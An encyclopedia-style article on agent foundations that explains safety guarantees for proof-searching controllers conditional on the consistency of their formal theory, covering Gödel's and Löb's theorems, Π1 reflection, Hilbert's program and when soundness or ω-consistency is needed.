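# Safety guarantees conditional on the consistency of an agent's formal system

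## What the guarantee says, and why its condition cannot be removed from inside

A consistency-conditional guarantee is a mathematical theorem about a computer agent, of the form "if the theory T is consistent, then the agent behaves safely", where T is the formal theory the agent uses to prove things before it acts. The idea belongs to agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents using logic and decision theory. It rests on results from 1931 and 1955 about what a formal theory can prove about itself.

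An agent of this kind acts only on proofs. Any statement can be proved from contradictory axioms, including "this action is safe" for the worst available action, so the guarantee is conditional on the axioms being consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. The agent therefore cannot remove the condition by proving from the same axioms that they are consistent.

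### An agent that waits for a proof

Suppose a water tank controller has a short list of possible actions and a program that models the tank. Given an action and a step number, the program computes the water level at that step. "Action a is safe" means that for every step n, the level at step n after action a is below the rim. Programs and actions both have number codes, so T can express this as a statement about numbers, written Safe(a).

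The controller goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a T-proof of Safe(a) for some action a on its list. If so, it performs a and moves to the next string. If not, it moves on without acting. The search has no time limit, and the controller acts on every such proof it finds, not only the first.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes the general pattern of an agent that has a logical statement as its goal and takes an action only if it can prove that taking the action implies the goal. A current version comes from open-source game theory, which studies programs that read each other's code before choosing a move. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) work with DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which cooperates in a Prisoner's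 Dilemma only if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. They assume that the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, which is a stronger assumption than consistency.

All of this concerns the model of the tank, and no theorem about the program helps if the real tank has a crack in it. Hibbard argues similarly that an agent knows its environment only through observations, so its proofs about the environment depend on assumed prior probabilities and on its memory being uncorrupted. He is right, but these assumptions are separate from the condition on T, which would remain even if the model of the tank were perfect.

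### Theories, proofs and numbers

A theory consists of the rules of logic and a list of axioms that a program can print out. A proof is a finite list of lines in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by those rules, so a program can check it. A theory is consistent if none of its proofs ends in a contradiction such as 0=1.

Three theories come up often. Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) deals with functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. Peano arithmetic (PA) adds induction for every property expressible in the language of arithmetic. Standard set theory (ZFC) is stronger still and suffices for nearly all ordinary mathematics. The safety guarantee is itself a theorem, so it must be proved in some theory, called the base theory. Logicians prefer a weak base theory that hardly anyone doubts, usually PRA.

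Proofs have number codes too. So "no number codes a T-proof of 0=1" is a sentence of arithmetic, and its name is Con(T).

Logicians sort arithmetical sentences by their pattern of "for every" and "there is". Salehi (2017), in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, gives the usual definition. At the bottom are formulas in which every such phrase has a bound, so that a finite check settles each case. Each higher level adds a layer of unbounded ones. Three classes matter for safety goals:

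- A Π1 sentence (read "pi-one") has the form "for every number n, S(n)", where a computation can check S. "The water never reaches the rim" is one. A single overflow refutes it, and no amount of watching confirms it.
- A Σ1 sentence ("sigma-one") has the form "there is a number n with S(n)". "The pump eventually stops" is one. Seeing the pump stop confirms it, and waiting never refutes it.
- A Π2 sentence has the form "for every m there is an n with S(m,n)". "Whenever someone presses the call button, the lift eventually comes" is one. No finite stretch of observation settles it either way.

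Safe(a) in the tank example and Con(T) are both Π1 sentences. Each is a claim that something never occurs, about water in Safe(a) and about proofs in Con(T).

Mathematicians wrote the axioms of PA to describe the standard numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but other structures satisfy the same axioms and contain extra elements larger than every standard number. In such a structure, "the pump eventually stops" can be true because the pump stops at a nonstandard step, which no real run ever reaches. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018), a paper on operator algebras with an appendix on this subject, raises the same possibility for ZFC, that a Turing machine might halt, as far as the theory is concerned, after a nonstandard number of steps. Real controllers run for a standard number of steps, and safety claims about them concern standard numbers.

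### Gödel's theorem and Löb's

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955: if T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently strong theory T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for those φ that T already proves, even though one might expect it to prove this for every φ.

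Gödel's theorem follows from applying Löb's theorem to the sentence 0=1. Since T refutes 0=1, Con(T) is equivalent in T to "if 0=1 is provable in T, then 0=1". So if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0=1, and T is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem itself has a short proof. Write □φ for "φ is provable in T". Salehi lists the three facts about provability that the argument needs:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
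2. T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
3. T proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

It also needs a self-referential sentence G that T proves equivalent to "□G → φ". The diagonal lemma, a standard construction, supplies one. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. From the equivalence, T proves G → (□G → φ). By facts 1 and 2, T then proves □G → (□□G → □φ). By fact 3, T proves □G → □□G, so it also proves □G → □φ. Together with the supposition, this gives □G → φ. That is equivalent to G, so T proves G. By fact 1, T also proves □G, and therefore φ.

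Proving fact 3 takes most of the work, and Salehi remarks that the full proof appears in very few places. He also points out that this reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves that if Con(T) is true, then Con(T) is not provable in T.

Salehi calls the theorem sensitive to how one expresses consistency. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes much further and denies that the sentence Con(T) is what genuine consistency requires.

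### One bad action and an unlimited search

In the tank example, let h be the action "open the inlet fully and shut the outlet". The model program computes that after h, the water passes the rim at step 40. T contains enough arithmetic to repeat this computation, so T proves that Safe(h) is false. Will the controller ever perform h?

Suppose T is consistent. Since T proves that h is unsafe, it cannot also prove Safe(h). The search for a proof of Safe(h) therefore never ends, and the controller never performs h.

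If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence in its language, including Safe(h). An unlimited search will eventually find that proof, and the controller will flood the building.

So the sentence "the controller never performs h" is true exactly when Con(T) is. The argument for this uses only elementary facts about proofs, so it can be formalized in T, and T proves that the two sentences are equivalent. If T proved that the controller never performs h, it would therefore prove Con(T), and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent.

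T proves that h is dangerous, and the controller performs an action only if it finds a proof that the action is safe. Yet T cannot prove that the controller will leave h alone, because T cannot rule out a second T-proof, somewhere far down the list of strings, that h is safe. This is a limit on what T can prove about its own proofs, not about water.

The argument needs only one direction of the equivalence, that if the controller never performs h, then T is consistent. This holds for every action h on the controller's list, because if T were inconsistent, the controller would eventually perform all of them. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove that the controller never performs h, whether or not h is harmful.

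Löb's theorem extends the result to actions whose safety T leaves undecided. By construction, the controller performs a exactly when Safe(a) is provable in T. So "if the controller performs a, then a is safe" amounts to "if Safe(a) is provable in T, then Safe(a)", and T proves this conditional exactly when it proves Safe(a). Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, studies agents that may act once they have proved a suitable sentence. He sets out to repair this difficulty, that such agents cannot affirm the consistency and soundness of their own reasoning.

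Redesigning the controller helps up to a point. If its search is capped at k characters, as DupocBot's is, then "the controller never performs h" is the finite claim that no string of up to k characters is a proof of Safe(h). If the claim is true, T proves it by checking each of those strings. The appendix of *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* makes the same observation about consistency. For each ordinary number n, a theory such as ZFC can confirm that its first n consequences contain no contradiction, if they contain none. It cannot prove this for all n at once, because that would be proving its own consistency, Con(T).

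Checking every string up to the cap is infeasible unless the cap is very low (fifty symbols and a cap of 1,000 characters give about 10^1699 strings), but a low cap makes the controller miss safe actions whose proofs are long. Each new cap also needs a new proof.

Another redesign has the controller stop permanently after its first action. If that action was a, the whole run is a finite computation, so T can prove by replaying it that the controller did a, stopped, and never did h. This result doesn't assume that T is consistent, but the proof is available only after the controller has acted, so it gives no guarantee in advance.

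### A program of 215 states

Programs with essentially the same behaviour as the tank controller exist in full detail. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) begins with a Turing machine that lists the theorems of ZFC one after another and halts if it reaches 0=1. (A Turing machine is the simplest standard model of a computer, consisting of a tape and a finite table of rules.) The machine runs forever exactly when ZFC is consistent, so a consistent ZFC cannot prove that the machine runs forever. Replacing "halt" with "perform h" gives a program close to the tank controller.

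They expected the direct design to need far more states, so they built a 7,910-state machine that instead searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman. According to Friedman, the truth of this statement implies that ZFC is consistent. If the machine runs forever, then ZFC is consistent, so ZFC cannot prove that the machine runs forever. Friedman's statement is equivalent to the consistency of a set theory stronger than ZFC, so if the machine halted, the stronger theory would be inconsistent, but ZFC might still be consistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page that tracks the records in this area, adds that Friedman's result has no published proof.

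The direct design turned out to be smaller. By the end of May 2016, Stefan O'Rear had a 748-state machine that looks for contradictions in set theory itself. Andrew Wade reached 432 states in August 2025, and four more records followed in October 2026. The smallest machine now on BusyBeaverWiki's list has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026, and the list links to a formalisation in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The formalisation is a real improvement in reliability. In Ligocki and House's notes on the earlier machines, Ligocki says that all the results up to 432 were open to small bugs and that he knew of nobody who had looked into formally verifying them.

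House explains that the machines from O'Rear's to Wade's test ZFC without the axioms of regularity and choice. This makes no difference, because PRA proves that the smaller theory is consistent if and only if ZFC is. A mechanical translation turns any contradiction in ZFC into one in the smaller theory. So PRA, which is far too weak to prove ZFC consistent, can still prove useful sentences that have Con(ZFC) as a condition.

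The 215-state machine uses two tape symbols, so its table has 430 entries. Anyone can read the whole program, and each step is trivial. Yet if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the program never halts, so size and obscurity are not what make the behaviour of such programs unprovable.

### Three claims that sound alike

Discussions of Gödel and safe agents tend to run these together:

- T proves that this action is safe.
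- The base theory proves "if Con(T), then every action the agent takes is safe".
- T proves that every action the agent will ever take is safe.

Gödel's theorem does not stop T from proving that a particular action is safe. A proof that shutting the inlet is safe may take only ten lines, and the controller depends on such proofs. But an inconsistent T would also prove that shutting the inlet is safe, so anyone who relies on the proof is relying at least on T's consistency.

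A consistent T cannot prove the blanket claim that every action the unlimited controller will ever take is safe. Since T proves that h is unsafe, proving the blanket claim would also let T prove that the controller never performs h, and therefore Con(T). A stronger theory may well prove the blanket claim. For example, ZFC proves that PA is consistent and even sound, so it proves unconditionally that a controller using PA takes only safe actions. Anyone who accepts the result on that basis is trusting ZFC. The obstacle matters because an agent would want to prove the blanket claim about a successor that uses the same T.

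*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws a much broader conclusion, that nobody can verify even a fixed AGI once. Its reasons include Gödel's incompleteness and Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they have a given property of behaviour. Neither theorem establishes this by itself. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works on every program, but it allows a proof about one program designed with that proof in mind, such as the tank controller.

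PRA can prove the conditional theorem about the controller, because the proof only requires reasoning about T-proofs from outside T. Salehi, following the philosopher Michael Detlefsen, recommends separating the theory used for reasoning from the theory being reasoned about, since the two have different requirements. For the action h, the proof is already complete, because PRA verifies the T-proof that h is unsafe and proves that a T-proof of Safe(h) would combine with it to give a T-proof of 0=1. If T contains PRA, as PA and ZFC in effect do, then T proves the same conditional but cannot prove its condition, Con(T). To cover every action at once, PRA must also prove that if T is consistent, any action T proves safe is safe. This holds for a Π1 goal such as "the water never reaches the rim".

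## The view that consistency is enough when the goal is that something never happens

A short proof shows that if T is consistent and proves a Π1 sentence, that sentence is true of the standard numbers. For a goal of the form "this never happens", consistency therefore guarantees as much as the truth of T's axioms would. The guarantee holds even if some of the axioms are false, and it doesn't require belief in the infinite sets they describe. This is the best case for a guarantee conditional on consistency.

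### A tank that must stay below 100

A tank's water level starts at 40 and must stay below 100. At each step, half the water drains, the remaining level is rounded down to a whole number, and then the inlet adds a fixed inflow. The controller's possible actions are different inflow settings.

With inflow 30 the levels run 40, 50, 55, 57, 58, 59, 59, and stay at 59. T can prove that this is safe at every step by using induction to show that the level is always at most 60. The level starts at 40. If it is at most 60 at one step, then half of it is at most 30, and adding 30 gives at most 60 at the next step. So the level never reaches 100.

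With inflow 60, the levels are 40, 80 and 100, so the tank fails at step 2. T can carry out this arithmetic, so it proves that the level at step 2 is not below 100. Suppose T also proved that inflow 60 is safe, meaning that the level is below 100 at every step n. Taking n = 2, T would then prove that the level at step 2 is below 100. T would therefore prove both a statement and its negation, which would make it inconsistent.

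The same is true of cases close to the limit. Inflow 50 raises the level to 99, where it stays. Inflow 51 raises it to 100 at step 5, and no consistent T proves that inflow 51 is safe.

This tank is simple enough to manage without proofs. There are only 100 possible levels below 100, and each level determines the next, so a simulation of 100 steps either hits the limit or starts to repeat itself. The theorem matters more for systems whose memory can grow indefinitely, where no fixed number of simulated steps is enough to answer the question.

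### The general argument

Suppose T proves "for every n, S(n)", where a computation can check S for any given number. Suppose also that the sentence is false, so that S(k) fails for some standard number k.

1. The check of S(k) is a finite computation that ends in "no". T includes basic arithmetic and can reproduce the computation line by line, so T proves that S(k) is false.
2. T proves S(n) for every n, so it also proves S(k).
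3. T therefore proves both S(k) and its negation, and is inconsistent.

So if T is consistent, there is no such k, and the sentence is true.

Only the first step depends on T's axioms, and it just requires T to be correct about basic arithmetic. T's other axioms can be false. For example, if PA is consistent, the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is false, but adding it to PA creates no contradiction, because PA does not prove its own consistency. By the argument above, every Π1 sentence the enlarged theory proves is true, so a controller that used it would still perform only safe actions. Adding a false Π1 axiom does create a contradiction, because a computation refutes it. If the axiom is "inflow 60 is safe", computing the tank's state at step 2 refutes it.

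The argument also covers systems with unpredictable inputs. Suppose rain adds an unpredictable amount between 0 and 10 units at each step. A single number can code any finite rainfall record, so "after every possible rainfall record, the level is below 100" is still a Π1 sentence. With inflow 30, T proves it by induction on "the level is at most 80". Many ordinary safety requirements have this form, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track, or that a program never writes outside its own memory. The argument fails for claims that something eventually happens, because no computation could find a counterexample to a false claim of that kind.

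### The same argument in PRA

PRA can carry out this reasoning too, because the argument is a recipe for turning one proof into another.

Let p be the code of a T-proof of "for every n, S(n)", and let k be a number for which S(k) fails. Define f(p,k) as the code of the following T-proof: copy out p, add the line S(k), append the computation that refutes S(k), and conclude 0=1. Building this needs only loops whose number of repetitions is set in advance, so PRA can define f. PRA also proves that f does its job, that is, that f(p,k) codes a T-proof of 0=1 whenever p and k are as described. If Con(T) holds, there is no T-proof of 0=1, so there is no such pair p and k. Hence PRA proves

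Con(T) → for every Π1 sentence φ, if T proves φ, then φ is true.

The part after the arrow is the reflection principle for Π1 sentences. *A classification of incompleteness statements* (Towsner and Walsh, 2025) writes reflection principles for other classes of sentences in the same form. PRA can express "φ is true" for Π1 sentences because one program can evaluate S(n) for every S and every n.

With this step, PRA proves that if T is consistent, every action the tank controller performs is safe, including actions no one has examined yet.

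The recipe also shows how long the contradiction would be. f would turn a thousand-line T-proof that inflow 51 is safe into a contradiction of about a thousand lines plus a five-step calculation. But if an action failed only at step 10^30, the contradiction produced by f would be far too long to write out. An inconsistent theory could have no short contradictions and still have a short proof that such an action is safe. So the absence of any known contradiction in T is not a substitute for Con(T) in the theorem.

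### Nothing weaker would do

Conversely, if every Π1 sentence that T proves is true, then T is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including "for every n, 0=1", which is Π1 and false.

This argument also works in PRA, so PRA proves that Con(T) and the reflection principle for Π1 sentences are equivalent. Walsh (2021), in *An Incompleteness Theorem via Ordinal Analysis*, notes that elementary arithmetic, a theory weaker than PRA, already proves the equivalence. Towsner and Walsh call a theory Π1-sound if all its Π1 theorems are true, and they restate Gödel's second theorem in these terms: if a Π1-sound theory is sufficiently strong and a program can list its axioms, then it does not prove its own Π1-soundness.

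Con(T) is therefore the weakest assumption that guarantees a designer that every Π1 theorem of T is true. If PRA proves that some other condition C gives the same guarantee, then PRA also proves that C implies Con(T).

The controller's safety can depend on Con(T) even when its list has only two actions. Suppose the list contains only inflow 30 and inflow 60. As with the harmful action h earlier, the controller avoids inflow 60 exactly when T is consistent. If inflow 30 is the only action on the list, the controller is safe whatever T is, but then the proof search is unnecessary.

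### Hilbert's real and ideal propositions

The idea that consistency can justify abstract methods comes from David Hilbert. In the 1920s he proposed to write all of mathematics as a formal system and then prove by elementary ("finitary") reasoning that the system is consistent. PRA is now the usual formalisation of such reasoning, although philosophers disagree about whether it is exactly what Hilbert meant.

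Hilbert (1927), in *The Foundations of Mathematics*, distinguished real propositions from ideal ones. Real propositions are essentially numerical equations and inequalities, which anyone can check by calculating. Ideal propositions mean nothing on their own, and mathematicians add them because they make the system simpler and more powerful, much as negative numbers do. Hilbert required only a proof of consistency to justify using them. According to Raatikainen (2003), in 1900 and 1904 Hilbert made the stronger claim that consistency guarantees that the sets of natural and real numbers exist. The argument about Π1 sentences doesn't need that claim.

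Hilbert's example in the lecture is Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and p, with p greater than 2, satisfy a^p + b^p = c^p. Nobody had proved it at the time, so he imagined a proof that used his ε-function, a device that picks out an object with a given property if there is one. If some such numbers did satisfy the equation, working out both sides would give a formal proof that the two sides are equal. But substituting the same numbers into the imagined proof would give a formal proof that the two sides are unequal. A consistency proof rules out this contradiction, so there are no such numbers. The argument about the tank is the same, with "the level at step n is below 100" in place of Fermat's inequality.

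Zach points out in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* that the argument uses the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) only for a statement about particular numbers, which a calculation settles. This matters because Hilbert was replying to L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected the law for infinite collections but had no reason to object to this use of it.

Hilbert still needed the consistency proof. He planned to take any supposed proof of 0=1 and replace its ε-terms, the expressions built with the ε-function, with ordinary numbers. Zach describes the simplest case, in which the proof contains one ε-term, standing for a number with some property A. Hilbert first replaces the term with 0 everywhere. If all the axioms used in the proof become true numerical statements, 0=1 cannot follow from them. If one becomes false, A must hold for some number n but not for 0. Hilbert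 then replaces the term with n instead, which makes all the axioms true. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026) describes the general aim as transforming proofs in the full system into proofs in a finitary, safe part of it.

In the 1927 lecture Hilbert wrongly said that the consistency proof could be given. Gödel's second theorem, announced in 1930, rules out any consistency proof for T that T itself could formalise. Shortly afterwards, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, John von Neumann found a counterexample to the substitution procedure that Hilbert's student Wilhelm Ackermann had proposed. Kripke (2022) observes in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* that the procedure would have proved more than consistency, since it would also have shown that T's Σ1 theorems are true. The Fermat argument still holds, because it works just as well when consistency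 is assumed.

### Kreisel's reading

It is uncertain how clearly Hilbert saw the general result. In *Hilbert and conservativeness*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Koskensilta (2005) asked how Hilbert knew that a consistency proof would have these consequences for real statements. A reply there suggests that Hilbert simply assumed finitary mathematics could settle every real statement.

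The Fermat passage, though, is evidence that by 1927 he had an actual argument, at least for statements like Fermat's.

Zach gives the logician Georg Kreisel most of the credit for the modern reading, in which the purpose of a consistency proof was always to show that abstract methods are safe to use for checkable statements. In 1951 Kreisel cited work by Paul Bernays, Hilbert's collaborator, showing that the procedures in certain consistency proofs do more than rule out 0=1. Given a proof of a general formula A(x) and a particular number, they produce a calculation confirming A for that number. From 1960 Kreisel pointed instead to the Fermat argument, which works no matter how consistency is proved. The tank controller's guarantee needs the Fermat argument because the guarantee assumes Con(T) and has no procedure to work with.

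This history is disputed, though the dispute does not affect the mathematics. *Hilbert's "Verunglueckter Beweis," the first epsilon theorem, and consistency proofs* argues that Hilbert and Bernays almost always described their aim as consistency alone, and that von Neumann, in 1931, was the first to describe it as showing that ideal methods prove only true real statements.

Koskensilta also states the result in a form that is useful for deciding what to believe. If a theory T1 proves that T2 is consistent, then, under the usual conditions, T1 proves every Π1 theorem of T2, because one can check the T2-proof line by line in T1 and then apply the reflection principle. For example, let T2 be ZFC and T1 be PRA with Con(ZFC) as an extra axiom. Someone who regards infinite sets as a fiction can accept T1, which is only about numbers, and still obtain every result of the form "this never happens"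 that ZFC proves.

The mathematician Hermann Weyl complained that Hilbert wanted to "secure not truth, but the consistency of analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Securing consistency does secure truth for Π1 sentences, so Weyl's complaint still applies only to the rest of mathematics.

The encyclopedia also reports a dispute between Craig Smorynski and Michael Detlefsen over how much Hilbert needed to show about abstract mathematics. Smorynski argues that abstract mathematics should prove no real statement that finitary mathematics can't prove, and that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem makes this impossible. Detlefsen replies that it is enough if abstract mathematics never conflicts with finitary mathematics. Detlefsen's standard is the right one for safety, because the tank's owner needs the water to stay below 100 and gains little from a second proof in a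 weaker theory. The results that only the stronger theory can prove are a reason to use it, because they let the controller perform more of the safe actions on its list.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A controller that never acts satisfies "every action the controller performs is safe", whatever T is, and so does one whose theory is too weak to prove any action safe. The guarantee is therefore not evidence that the controller is useful.

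The tank may also be unsafe while the controller waits. If the inlet is already running at 60 when the controller starts its search, the level reaches 100 at step 2, and the controller may not have acted by then. The designers have to show separately that doing nothing is safe, or start the system in a state where it is.

The guarantee also depends on whether the designers described the hazard correctly. Suppose they enter the height of the rim as 100 when it is really 58. T correctly proves that inflow 30 keeps the level below 100, but the water still reaches the rim at step 4.

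The designers can make a subtler mistake even with the correct height. Suppose the tank has two inlets, each with an inflow of 30, and the designers define Safe(a) as though a were the only action the controller will ever take. T proves that opening the first inlet is safe and that opening the second is safe, and both theorems are true. But the controller acts on every safety proof it finds, so it opens both inlets, the total inflow is 60, and the level reaches 100 within two steps. The consistency of T doesn't prevent this, and neither would a stronger assumption about T. The designers have to define Safe(a) to account for the controller's other actions.

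## The view that the agent's theory must be sound

When the goal is that something never happens, false axioms in the agent's theory T do no harm as long as T is consistent. Consistency is not enough when the goal is that something eventually happens, because a consistent theory can prove that a pump will stop when the pump will actually run forever. On the view that T must be sound, a safety guarantee should therefore assume that everything T proves about the standard numbers is true.

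Most goals require less than full soundness. 1-consistency is enough for a goal such as "the pump eventually stops", and consistency is enough if the goal includes a deadline. But the theory's axioms about the physical world must be true whatever form the goal takes, and no assumption about arithmetic can guarantee that.

### A consistent theory with a false theorem

The standard example is PA + ¬Con(PA), PA with the extra axiom "some number codes a PA-proof of 0=1". Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, describe it as a well-known theory that, if PA is consistent, is consistent but not sound.

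If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding ¬Con(PA) as an axiom causes no contradiction. This argument can be formalized in PRA, so PA and PA + ¬Con(PA) are equiconsistent. *On Guaspari's problem about partially conservative sentences* (2019) uses the consequence that PA + Con(PA) proves the consistency of PA + ¬Con(PA).

The extra axiom is a Σ1 sentence, and it is false if PA is consistent, so PA + ¬Con(PA) is not 1-consistent.

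The theory is not ω-consistent either. A short computation shows that a particular number, say 5,000, does not code a PA-proof of 0=1, and PA can reproduce that computation. So the theory proves that 0 does not code such a proof, that 1 does not, and so on, but it also proves that some number does. Deriving a contradiction would require all of these theorems at once, and a proof has only finitely many lines. In models of the theory, the number that codes the supposed proof is nonstandard.

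The theory even proves its own inconsistency, since a contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in any theory that includes PA.

### A pump that never stops

Suppose a controller runs a pump that will burn out unless it eventually stops. Like the tank controller, this controller searches for T-proofs, but it looks for proofs of Stops(a), a Σ1 sentence meaning "after action a, there is a step at which the pump is off".

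One action on the agent's list, s, starts the pump and a program that checks the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, one per step. The pump switches off when the program reaches a number that codes a PA-proof of 0=1.

If T is PA + ¬Con(PA), it proves Stops(s) in a few lines. The extra axiom states that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, so T proves that the program will reach such a number and switch off the pump. The controller finds this proof and starts the pump. But if PA is consistent, no such number exists, and the pump never stops.

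T proves that the pump stops, but for each particular step, such as step 1,000,000, it also proves that the pump is still running then.

So for this T, the statement "if T is consistent, every pump the controller starts eventually stops" is false. The argument that worked for the tank fails at its first step, which relies on a computation that refutes the false claim. If "the pump eventually stops" is false, each computation shows only that the pump has not stopped yet, which doesn't rule out its stopping later.

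Researchers have deliberately built consistent but unsound theories for self-modifying agents. Nobody would give a controller the axiom ¬Con(PA) by accident, but a more ordinary mistake can also make its theory unsound while leaving it consistent. Suppose a cleaning routine never finishes, T cannot prove this, and the designers add the axiom "the cleaning routine finishes". The enlarged theory is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a T-proof that the routine never finishes. If the routine looped in some obvious way, T would refute the new axiom and someone might notice the contradiction, but in this case there is none.

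Unsoundness is less of a worry for PA itself. People usually think PA is consistent because its axioms are true of the standard numbers, and this is equally a reason to think it sound. The danger comes mainly from axioms that designers add for a particular application.

### What the false axiom leaves alone

Georg Kreisel, whose reading of Hilbert supports the case for consistency, also proved that the axiom ¬Con(PA) is harmless for goals of the form "this never happens". PA + ¬Con(PA) proves no Π1 sentence that PA does not already prove. *A variety of partially conservative sentences* (2024) states the result for every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list. The proof for PA is short:

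1. Suppose PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a Π1 sentence π. Then PA + ¬π proves Con(PA).
2. If ¬π is true, a computation finds a counterexample to π, so PA proves ¬π. PA can carry out this reasoning itself. So PA + ¬π proves that PA proves ¬π.
3. If PA is consistent and proves ¬π, then adding ¬π to PA causes no contradiction. So PA + ¬π proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + ¬π is inconsistent, which means that PA proves π.

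A tank controller that uses PA + ¬Con(PA) therefore eventually performs exactly the same actions as one that uses PA. The argument about Π1 sentences showed only that its actions would be safe.

Adding the true axiom Con(PA) has the opposite effect, giving PA new Π1 theorems, including Con(PA) itself, but no new Σ1 theorems. *Doubly partially conservative sentences* (2025) derives the lack of new Σ1 theorems from the fact that PA + Con(PA) is 1-consistent. That theory's Σ1 theorems are therefore all true, and PA already proves every true Σ1 sentence, because the proof can give a specific number and verify that it has the required property. *A variety of partially conservative sentences* reports a more general result by Craig Smoryński, that T is 1-consistent exactly when adding Con(T) gives it no new Σ1 theorems.

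If a particular process stops, PA can prove it by writing out every step. Any axioms added to PA will therefore give either no new theorems of this kind or false ones, which weakens the case for powerful axioms when the goal is for one particular process to stop. The added axioms may still be useful because they can shorten proofs. If a process stops after 10^30 steps, nobody could store the step-by-step proof, but a stronger theory may have a proof that fits on a page.

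### Which assumption each goal needs

The classes of sentences continue past Π2. A Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an m such that for every n, S(m,n)", and Π3 and Σ3 sentences have three alternating layers of quantifiers. For each form of goal, the table gives an assumption about T which ensures that any goal of that form is true if T proves it. The last column gives the form of the assumption.

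| Form of the goal | Example | Assumption that suffices | Form of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π1 | The water never reaches the rim | Consistency | Π1 |
| Σ1 | The pump eventually stops | 1-consistency | Π2 |
| Π2 | The lift eventually answers every call | 1-consistency | Π2 |
| Σ2 | From some step on, the level stays below 100 | ω-consistency | Π3 |
| Π3 | After every restart, the level eventually stays below 100 | ω-consistency | Π3 |
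| Σ3 | In an endless series of lift programs, there is one that eventually answers every call | More than ω-consistency: every Σ3 theorem of T must be true | Π4 |
| Any arithmetical goal | | Soundness | No formula of arithmetic expresses it |

1-consistency is enough for Σ1 goals by definition, and it is also enough for Π2 goals. Suppose T is 1-consistent and proves "for every m there is an n with S(m,n)". Then for each call m, T proves "there is an n with S(m,n)". This is a Σ1 sentence, so it is true, and the lift therefore answers every call. No weaker condition is enough, because a false Σ1 theorem becomes a false Π2 theorem when a redundant "for every m" is added in front of it.

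Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, proves that every Π3 theorem of an ω-consistent theory is true. For a direct argument, suppose T proves "for every restart k, there is a step m after which the level stays below 100", but after restart 7 the level actually reaches 100 infinitely often. Then for each m, the sentence "after restart 7, the level reaches 100 at some step after m" is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves it. But T's Π3 theorem implies that for restart 7 there is some m after which the level never reaches 100. T therefore proves that such an m exists while also ruling out each of the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, which makes it ω-inconsistent. Σ2 goals need no separate proof, since adding an unused "for every k" turns a Σ2 sentence into a Π3 one.

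The assumptions also become harder to test further down the table. If T is inconsistent, a finite T-proof of 0=1 shows it. If T is consistent but not 1-consistent, T proves that some process stops when it actually runs forever, and no finite observation can show that the theorem is false. Full soundness raises a different problem. By Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, no arithmetical formula picks out exactly the true arithmetical sentences, so PRA cannot even express "if T is sound, then the agent behaves safely". Designers who want soundness have to choose a class of sentences and assume that T's theorems in that class are true.

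### Why ω-consistency fails for Σ3

The proof for Π3 goals relied on T's ability to prove every true Σ1 sentence. For Σ3 goals, T would have to prove more complicated truths, which it may be unable to do.

Suppose T proves that some program in the endless series answers every call, but in fact each program has a call that it never answers. For T to be ω-inconsistent, it would also have to prove, for each program individually, that the program fails. "Program 0 fails" means that some call to program 0 is still unanswered at every step. This is a Σ2 sentence, and T may be unable to prove it even though it is true, because T cannot always prove that a call will never be answered. T can leave each program's failure undecided, and then it is ω-consistent despite its false theorem.

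In 1955, Kreisel found an ω-consistent theory that proves a false sentence. His example uses a sentence κ that PA proves equivalent to "PA + κ is ω-inconsistent". A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some formula, it proves that some number satisfies the formula but also proves, for every number n, that n does not. The statement that PA + κ is ω-inconsistent is Σ3, and so is κ. The argument assumes that PA is sound. If κ were true, PA + κ would also be sound and therefore ω-consistent, which would make κ false. So κ is false, and PA + κ is ω-consistent even though it proves the false Σ3 sentence κ.

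Salehi shows that κ is equivalent to "PA is ω-inconsistent". Kreisel's theory is thus PA plus an axiom that denies PA's ω-consistency, just as the pump controller's theory was PA plus an axiom that denied PA's consistency.

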